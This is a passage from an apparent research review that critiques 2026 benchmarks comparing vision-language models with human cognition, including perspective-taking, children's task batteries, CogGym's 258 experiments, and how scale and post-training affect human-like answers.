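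The high scores are poor evidence of visual understanding. Without the photographs, Qwen2.5-VL still scored between 90% and 95%, and adding them raised its score by at most 2.5 points. Al Nazi and colleagues attribute this to their care in avoiding demeaning content, which led to correct answers that tend to describe people as capable and on good terms. Models trained to be agreeable prefer such answers even without seeing the photographs.

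Most models scored above 95% on questions about Colombia, France, Mexico and Romania, while InternVL-3.5 dropped to about 70–75% on Argentina and Russia. This cultural comparison is hard to interpret because it uses only 83 photographs in total, so a few difficult ones could produce such a gap.

### Geometric or social difficulty?

A model can fail to take another person's viewpoint because it can't work out the geometry or because it doesn't consider that the other person's view matters. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, tried to separate these causes with a test called FlipSet. Each picture shows characters on an upright card with a toy monkey behind it, and the question is what the monkey sees. If the card reads "81", the answer key gives "18", which is "81" rotated 180 degrees.

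Most of the models were older open ones. The 24 that took all the tests identified the monkey's view as different 90.4% of the time, but rotated the characters correctly only 26.1% of the time, against 25% for guessing. They answered the monkey question correctly 10.3% of the time and usually gave the camera's view instead. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have both abilities but can't combine them. But with rotation so close to chance, most of the models showed little of the second ability. Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters is better evidence for this conclusion. It always identified the view as different and rotated the characters correctly 50.5% of the time, but scored only 33.9% on the monkey question.

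Even this result is doubtful, because the answer key does not match the scene. Someone behind an upright card sees its blank back, or mirror writing if the ink shows through. The characters appear rotated by 180 degrees only to someone sitting across from a card that lies flat. In one published example, the card shows a "q" and a model answered that it would look like a "p" from the other side. That is correct for mirror writing, but the team marked it wrong because the key was "b".

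Training offers another way to separate the causes. If geometry is the obstacle, a model should improve once it learns to register which way a person is facing. Leonard and Murray (2026), in *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, added new tokens to LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 with 13 billion parameters. Before answering, the model wrote tokens for the positions of a person's shoulders and hips, and then one for the direction of the body, which the team had calculated for the training pictures from the line between the shoulders:

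θ = atan2(−Δy, Δx)

Here Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances from the left shoulder to the right shoulder in the picture. If the right shoulder is to the right of the left shoulder, the person is facing away from the camera and shares its left and right. If it is to the left, the person is facing the camera. A control model learned the same information in ordinary words. The table gives the percentage of left–right questions each model answered correctly.

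| Test | Person's left and right | Before training | Body tokens | Same information in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated figures | same as camera's | 100 | 95 | 80 |
| | reversed | 0 | 95 | 85 |
| Toy figures | same as camera's | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| | reversed | 27 | 78 | 66 |
| Photographs | same as camera's | 83 | 58 | 71 |
| | reversed | 14 | 86 | 89 |
| Photographs, including animals and furniture | all | 40 | 54 | 63 |

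The team had trained the model only on photographs, but the gain carried over to other kinds of picture. A second set of tokens, which gave the direction of objects as well as people, raised the last score to 62%. But on ordinary photographs, the model got worse when the person's left and right matched the camera's, so one bias had partly replaced another. The tests are also small, most with no more than about 45 pictures.

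Leonard and Murray conclude that perspective-taking requires a special internal format, but the control model did nearly as well without one, and better on photographs. It is also unclear whether the model learned to rotate anything. The shoulders of a person standing upright stay at about the same height however far the body turns, so θ mainly distinguishes facing the camera from facing away, which is enough for a rule about when to swap left and right. The team did not test whether the gain extends to other tasks, such as working out how a symbol looks to someone else or which objects a partner can see.

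Geometry is therefore an obstacle for Level 2 questions, at least in older models, although knowing which way a person faces removes much of the difficulty with left and right. Geometry explains little of the failure on the Director Task, where models made the same mistake with a text grid that already marked what the director could not see. The difficulty in that task is deciding whose view a request refers to, and the newest models mostly decide correctly when the prompt makes that clear.

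## Large test batteries: children's tasks and 258 published experiments

Nine models were tested on both the Director Task and the triangle films, and none resembled adults on both. But two tasks are too few to show where models generally resemble people. A test battery gives the same models many tasks under the same conditions. LEVANTE-bench, released in June 2026, uses tasks for schoolchildren, and CogGym, released in September 2026, uses published experiments.

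### Six tasks for schoolchildren

The Learning Variability Network Exchange (LEVANTE) is an international project that distributes free tests of children's development and collects the results. For LEVANTE-bench, Tan and colleagues chose six of the project's tasks and used the answers of 1,547 children aged 5 to 12. Of these, 1,020 did the tasks at school in Colombia, 339 at home in Germany and 188 in a laboratory in Canada.

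| Task | What the child or model does | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Match a word to a picture | 4 |
| Sentence understanding | Match a sentence to a picture | 4 |
| Mathematics | Identify or compare numbers, calculate, use fractions | 4 |
| Theory of mind | Answer a question about what characters in a story believe or feel | 2 to 4 |
| Matrix reasoning | Find the missing picture in a three-by-three grid | 4 |
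| Mental rotation | Tell a rotated copy of a shape from its mirror image | 2 |

The children's version adapts to each child, so stronger children get harder questions and raw percentages would be misleading. LEVANTE instead estimates an ability θ for each child and a difficulty δ for each question. In the simplest version,

P(child i answers question j correctly) = e^(θᵢ − δⱼ) / [1 + e^(θᵢ − δⱼ)]

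A child whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and a child whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. The full version of the model also allows for lucky guesses. Tan and colleagues used these estimates to work out how each child would have done on questions the child never saw.

They tested 19 open models, with 256 million to 38 billion parameters, and three commercial ones: GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Larger models were generally more accurate. Models did well on vocabulary, sentences and mathematics. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every mathematics question in the analysis right. But even the commercial models struggled with matrix reasoning, and every model was close to chance on mental rotation.

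The set-up may have lowered some models' scores. The pictures were only 512 by 512 pixels and may have lost small details. The team turned on step-by-step reasoning where a model offered it, but capped answers at 1,024 tokens for open models and 2,048 for commercial ones. In preliminary tests, some small models used up their tokens on reasoning before they gave an answer. Running the tasks again with full-size pictures and a higher cap would show how much these limits matter.

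The wording of the prompt is a less likely explanation for the failure on mental rotation. In the preliminary tests, one small Qwen model's vocabulary score ranged from 48% to 84% depending on the prompt, but no prompt reliably raised a model above chance on mental rotation. Three models with extra training in spatial reasoning each scored exactly 59%, which a model could also get by favouring one answer position. The team ran these tests on small models, so they are weaker evidence about the commercial ones.

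### Do models make children's mistakes?

Tan and colleagues compared the models with children in three ways. At the level of whole tasks, they tested whether the tasks that were hard for children were also hard for models. Larger and more accurate models matched the children's pattern of results more closely, but even the commercial models matched it less closely than two random halves of the children matched each other. Models' high scores on vocabulary and low scores on mental rotation seem to account for most of the gap. The correlation is also imprecise because it covers only six tasks.

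Within each task, the team compared which questions were hard for children and for models, and the correlations were mostly positive but small. In mathematics, children did relatively well on addition and poorly on fractions and multiplication, while models had the most trouble counting objects in a picture. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than three-dimensional ones. The reverse was true for models, although this means little when they are scoring close to chance.

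The most detailed comparison used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a model's answers and those of children at different levels of ability. In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, larger models matched high-ability children better. The smallest models matched low-ability children, who were often younger. This could mean that small models make the same mistakes as young children, but the measure can produce this pattern even when they don't.

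Suppose 40% of low-ability children choose the right picture, and 25%, 20% and 15% choose the three wrong ones. Among high-ability children, 97% choose the right picture and 1% choose each of the others. The table gives the divergence for two invented models, calculated with the team's constant of 10⁻¹². Lower values mean a closer match.

| Model | Low-ability children | High-ability children |
|---|---|---|
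| Guesses among the four pictures | 0.07 | 1.22 |
| Always chooses the right picture | 15.3 | 0.66 |

The guessing model matches the weaker children and the perfect model matches the stronger ones, but neither tends to choose a particular wrong picture. The result is therefore good evidence that small models are about as accurate and as variable as younger children, but weak evidence that they make the same specific mistakes. A stricter test would check, among wrong answers only, whether models and children choose the same picture.

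### A model trained on children's own experience

LEVANTE-bench included no model trained on what children see and hear. Some of the same researchers later trained such models in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026), using 2,441 hours of English-language head-camera video from 48 children. The models learned to match the words in each utterance with the camera image from that moment. The idea is that a child who often sees a banana when someone says "banana" can work out what the word means.

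The best model picked the right picture for common objects 81.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But its visual encoder had already been trained on about 1.7 billion internet images, and models whose encoders were trained only on the children's video did far worse. On the harder LEVANTE vocabulary test, the best model scored only 48%, partly because many of the words never occurred in its training data.

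Children and models also differed in how their learning progressed. Frank and colleagues converted training data into years of experience by assuming that a child is awake for 4,000 hours a year. At age one, children recognise few of the common words, although they have had more hours of experience than the models. They then learn much faster than the models. The conversion is rough, because the models saw the same material many times in random order, but it shows how two learners can reach similar scores in very different ways.

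### Newer models on rotation and matrices

Other tests from 2026 suggest that models have improved, though unevenly, on the two weak points seen in LEVANTE-bench. In *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) gave 21 VLMs 1,391 puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Each type of puzzle had an abstract version with geometric shapes and a natural version with pictures of real objects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of the five types. The row for older models is the average of 17 models.

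| | Rotation, abstract | Rotation, natural | Matrices, abstract | Matrices, natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 26 | 35 | 29 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 80 | 60 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77 | 74 | 46 | 86 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 85 | 35 | 80 | 80 |
| People | 93 | 98 | 88 | 97 |

These scores show that leading models can solve many rotation problems, but the puzzles differ from the children's, so we can't tell from them how the newer models would do on LEVANTE-bench. Success can also be limited to one kind of rotation problem. GPT-5.6 Sol was the best model at rotating abstract figures but among the weaker ones with real objects, and increasing its reasoning effort from medium to high did not change either score.

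Letting a model manipulate the picture helps much more. When OpenAI's older o3 could crop and rotate images and run code, its score on natural rotation rose from 40% to 92%. With these tools, the model may rotate the picture instead of working out what the rotated object would look like, so the higher score is not evidence of better mental rotation.

Results from two other test sets suggest the same weakness. In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), models scored between 3.5% and 40.1% on 90-degree rotations. In *BabyVision* (2026), which uses tasks that children aged 3 to 12 can solve, models failed most at following lines through crossings and imagining three-dimensional shapes.

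### One format for 258 experiments

LEVANTE-bench uses tasks that children of different ages can do in a few minutes. Wu and colleagues wanted CogGym to cover a much wider range of human reasoning, so they collected 258 experiments from 100 papers and more than 30 laboratories. Of these, 91 use text, 82 use images and 85 use video. Most concern everyday reasoning about objects, causes, other people, morality or language, and many have no correct answer.

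The laboratories had built their experiments with different software, some of it outdated. The team therefore designed a common format, Experiment Markup Language (EML), which stores an experiment as data instead of as a program. An experiment in this format has four parts:

- the design, such as the conditions and the order of the trials
- the instructions, practice trials and comprehension checks
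- the trials, each with its text, pictures or video and its questions
- the human answers

Every question has a label, such as "cause_rating", that also appears in the human data. This lets a program pair each model's answer with the human answers to the same question without new code for every experiment.

An AI agent writes the first EML version from the paper and the original materials. A researcher compares the result with the original on screen and asks for corrections, which takes about an hour per experiment. The team also had an agent check details such as the number of trials and the ends of the rating scales, and asked the original authors whether the new version could lead participants to behave differently. EML can't yet handle experiments in which later trials depend on earlier answers, such as blicket machine tasks where participants choose their own tests.

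### How close the best models come

The team tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, so the leading models of late 2026 are missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro fit people's average answers best on all three kinds of material.

| R² with people's average answers | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, all experiments | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
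| Gemini 3.1 Pro, experiments with reliability data | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Human reliability | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The headline average for video, 0.43, is doubtful. The team could estimate human reliability for only 179 experiments, and Gemini's fit averaged 0.23 on the 62 of those that use video. Its fit on the other 23 video experiments would have to average about 0.97, better than the human reliability figure, to bring the average for all 85 up to 0.43. Missing results could explain part of this, or one of the two averages may be wrong. The lower average is more consistent with the team's remark that most video experiments fall between 0 and 0.3, and it is fairer to compare with human reliability.

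Only Gemini and Qwen models have video scores, so CogGym can't show how models from OpenAI or Anthropic would do on video. The poor results may come from trouble following moving objects, the length of the material, or weak reasoning about what happens.

On video, models are even further from people in the spread of their answers. When the team asked models to estimate how a group of people would respond, Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimates had an average distance of 0.25 from the real distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Spreading answers evenly over all options would give 0.29, and two halves of the human participants differ by 0.07. On text, the best models had a distance of only 0.10.

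Progress has been slower than in mathematics, science and coding, where the models' scores on several well-known benchmarks came close to the maximum over the same two years. On text, GPT-4o, from 2024, had an R² of 0.52, about the same as GPT-5.2's 0.51. On images, GPT-5.2 was clearly better, at 0.47 compared with 0.30. Wu and colleagues suggest that progress was slower because developers can train models on millions of mathematics and coding problems with answers that a program can check, but have no such signal for how much blame people assign to someone. This explanation is plausible, but R² and percentage correct are different scales, so the two rates of progress aren't directly comparable.

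Wu and colleagues have changed their reading of the trend. Their earlier project page, from spring 2026, described 320 experiments and 35 models, with most models scoring between 0.23 and 0.33, and concluded that progress had largely stagnated. The September paper covers fewer experiments and more models from the same two years, and reports a clear rise. Conclusions about the trend therefore depend on which experiments and models the average includes.

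### Large differences within each topic

Gemini 3.1 Pro was less human-like on physical reasoning than on the other four topics the team compared, with an average R² of 0.33 for images and 0.24 for video. The visual material may also contribute to this gap, because physical experiments often show complex, continuous scenes, while experiments on other topics more often use still pictures or simple grids. A fairer comparison would ask physical and social questions about the same scenes.

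Gemini matched people almost perfectly on one experiment and hardly at all on another within the same topic, and sometimes within the same paper. A good result on one theory-of-mind experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on another. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini tended to do well and badly on the same experiments, which suggests that the difficulty comes largely from the material rather than from the peculiarities of one model.

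The paper gives examples of clear disagreement, which the team chose as illustrations:

- In one experiment, a cloth covers an object and the participant chooses which of two uncovered objects it is. Almost everyone (97%) recognised a bicycle. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 chose a table in all ten runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in nine. Gemini explained that the cloth outlined a flat surface with four legs, so it had read the outline of the cloth as the shape of the object.
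- In another, pirates walk past a nearby map without picking it up and start digging. People inferred that the pirates already knew where the treasure was, giving an average rating of 82 out of 100. Claude's average was 28 and GPT-5.2's was 36. Gemini gave ratings of 80 to 85 in some runs and 20 to 30 in others.
- In a third, an unknown program has produced the numbers 15, 39 and 35. Only two of 11 people thought that 41 was likely to come next, while all three models always said it was, because it is odd. The models' answer isn't a mistake. People also seem to consider how close a new number is to the others.

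### Could the gap come from the data?

A low fit could arise without any difference between models and people, if the human data were unreliable or if converting an experiment to the new format changed it. Wu and colleagues therefore reran 15 randomly chosen experiments with 521 people. The new participants' average answers matched the original ones with a mean R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

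A correlation of 0.84 is a more realistic ceiling than the reliability figures of 0.92 to 0.95, because a new sample also differs in who takes part and when. The gap to this ceiling is smaller but still substantial, and it varies greatly between experiments. In three of the 15, Gemini matched the original answers at least as well as the new participants did. In two video experiments, people reached 0.92 and 0.82, while Gemini reached 0.21 and 0.15. Most of the reruns had about 30 participants, so small differences in individual experiments mean little.

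Memorisation could distort the results in the other direction by making models look more human-like than they are. The team showed models the anonymised materials of 175 text and image experiments and asked which paper they came from. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 of them, Gemini 3 Flash for 18 and Claude Opus 4.7 for five. Models did not fit people's answers significantly better on experiments whose titles they recalled more accurately. All three correlations were about 0.1, however, so the test can't exclude a small effect. A model might also remember a paper's findings without remembering its title.

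A third possibility is that models differ from people because they reason better. When naming silhouettes, most models were both more accurate and less human-like. On the 11 CogGym experiments with accuracy figures, people were right 79% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant. These results give no sign that Gemini's low fit comes from superhuman accuracy, but 11 experiments are too few to rule it out for the whole collection. Many questions have no correct answer, so superhuman accuracy isn't possible on them.

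### The same effect with different errors

A high R² does not show that a model makes mistakes as often as people do, or makes the same kinds of mistakes. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined both by converting 13 classic experiments on memory, attention, social reasoning and confidence into text, giving them to 54 open language models and comparing the results with published human data.

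In one of the experiments, the n-back task, participants see one letter at a time and say whether it matches the letter two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which appeared recently but in the wrong place. Both people and models wrongly accepted lures more often than other non-matching letters. But models also wrongly accepted 33% of those other letters, compared with 7% for people, so measuring only the effect of lures would make the models seem more human-like than they are.

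The Stroop task gives a similar result. In the text version, the model has to name a colour label and ignore a colour word that may contradict it. Both people and models make more errors when the two conflict, but the size of the effect differs greatly between them.

| | Accuracy without conflict | Accuracy with conflict | Answered with the word itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 93% | 4% |
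| Models | 93% | 56% | 38% |

Hou and colleagues also asked models how confident they were. They measured how often a correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 means the ratings do not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. People scored 0.71 and models 0.57. For the 48 models where the team could calculate the same measure from the probabilities of the answer tokens, the average was about 0.7, close to the human score. The token probabilities therefore contained usable information about the models' accuracy that their stated confidence mostly did not reflect.

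In another task, participants bet one or two sweets on their answers. Thirty-seven models, including some that were usually right, always made the same bet. A rerun with the letters A and B in place of the amounts suggested that most of these models had a bias toward one label, so the bets are a poor measure of confidence.

No people took the text versions, so some of the differences may come from the conversion. The models' errors in the n-back task can't be failures of memory in the human sense, because all the earlier letters stay in the text. Some models may have misunderstood the task, although the excess of false alarms was just as large among the 32 models that passed a basic check. All but three of the models answered without reasoning first, and the team tested no commercial models.

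### Does scale make models more human-like?

In CogGym, larger open models fitted people's answers better. The correlation between R² and the logarithm of parameter count was about 0.8 for text and video and 0.75 for images. Among the Qwen3.5 models, R² on text rose from 0.08 with 0.8 billion parameters to 0.49 with 35 billion.

Newer models also tend to be larger, so Wu and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of size and release date:

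R² = β(size) × log₁₀(parameters) + β(time) × release date + error

Model size had a clear effect on scores for text, images and video. With size held constant, newer models were not significantly better on text or images, and on video they gained only 0.026 a year. For example, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.48 on text, while the newer Llama 3.3, which is the same size, scored 0.46. The analysis covers only open models, because companies seldom publish the size of commercial ones. It also can't separate the effect of size from that of training data, because larger models are often trained on more data.

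*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar trend in moral dilemmas of the kind that a self-driving car might face. Across 75 model configurations, the distance D between a model's preferences and people's fell with the number of parameters S:

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

At this rate, a tenfold increase in size reduces the distance by only about 21%, and halving the distance requires a model about 1,000 times as large. The formula explains half of the variation between models, so size is far from the only factor.

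Results from CogBattery are less favourable. For its nine largest models without built-in reasoning (27 billion parameters or more), the difference from people nearly disappeared on the Stroop task, but the excess of false alarms on the n-back task remained. Across all 13 experiments, larger models were not consistently closer to people. The two collections' results may differ partly because Hou and colleagues compared the size of each effect, which R² does not measure. The collections also contain different experiments, so this explanation needs to be tested on a shared set.

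The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant also affects human fit. A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, reason or process images, which is called post-training. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, compared the two kinds of model on Psych-201, a collection of written transcripts of experiments with 208,021 participants. They measured how much probability p a model gives to each answer that a person actually chose:

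score for one answer = −ln p

A model that gives the person's answer a probability of 50% scores 0.69, and one that gives it 10% scores 2.30, so lower is better. Base models predicted people's answers better than post-trained models in almost every comparison, and newer base models generally did better than older ones. The gap between base and post-trained models grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These effects are small, but they appeared in all three model families and for all three kinds of post-training. The gap was largest on language and reasoning tasks, perhaps because developers reward models for correct answers, while people often rely on rules of thumb.

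*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports that training a model on which responses people prefer can make it behave less like people, even when people wrote all the responses, because the answer people like best is not always the one they would give.

CogGym can't confirm this difference, because it tested almost no models without such training. It did include Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that researchers had trained on human answers from psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues found that this training improved predictions on new tasks by 0.28 standard deviations. But on CogGym's text experiments, Centaur's R² was 0.42, below the 0.48 of the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B assistant. Psych-201 transcripts include a participant's earlier answers, which a model can use to predict the next one, while CogGym compares average answers to separate questions. A model can therefore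 get better at predicting a particular person's next answer without getting better at matching people's average answers.
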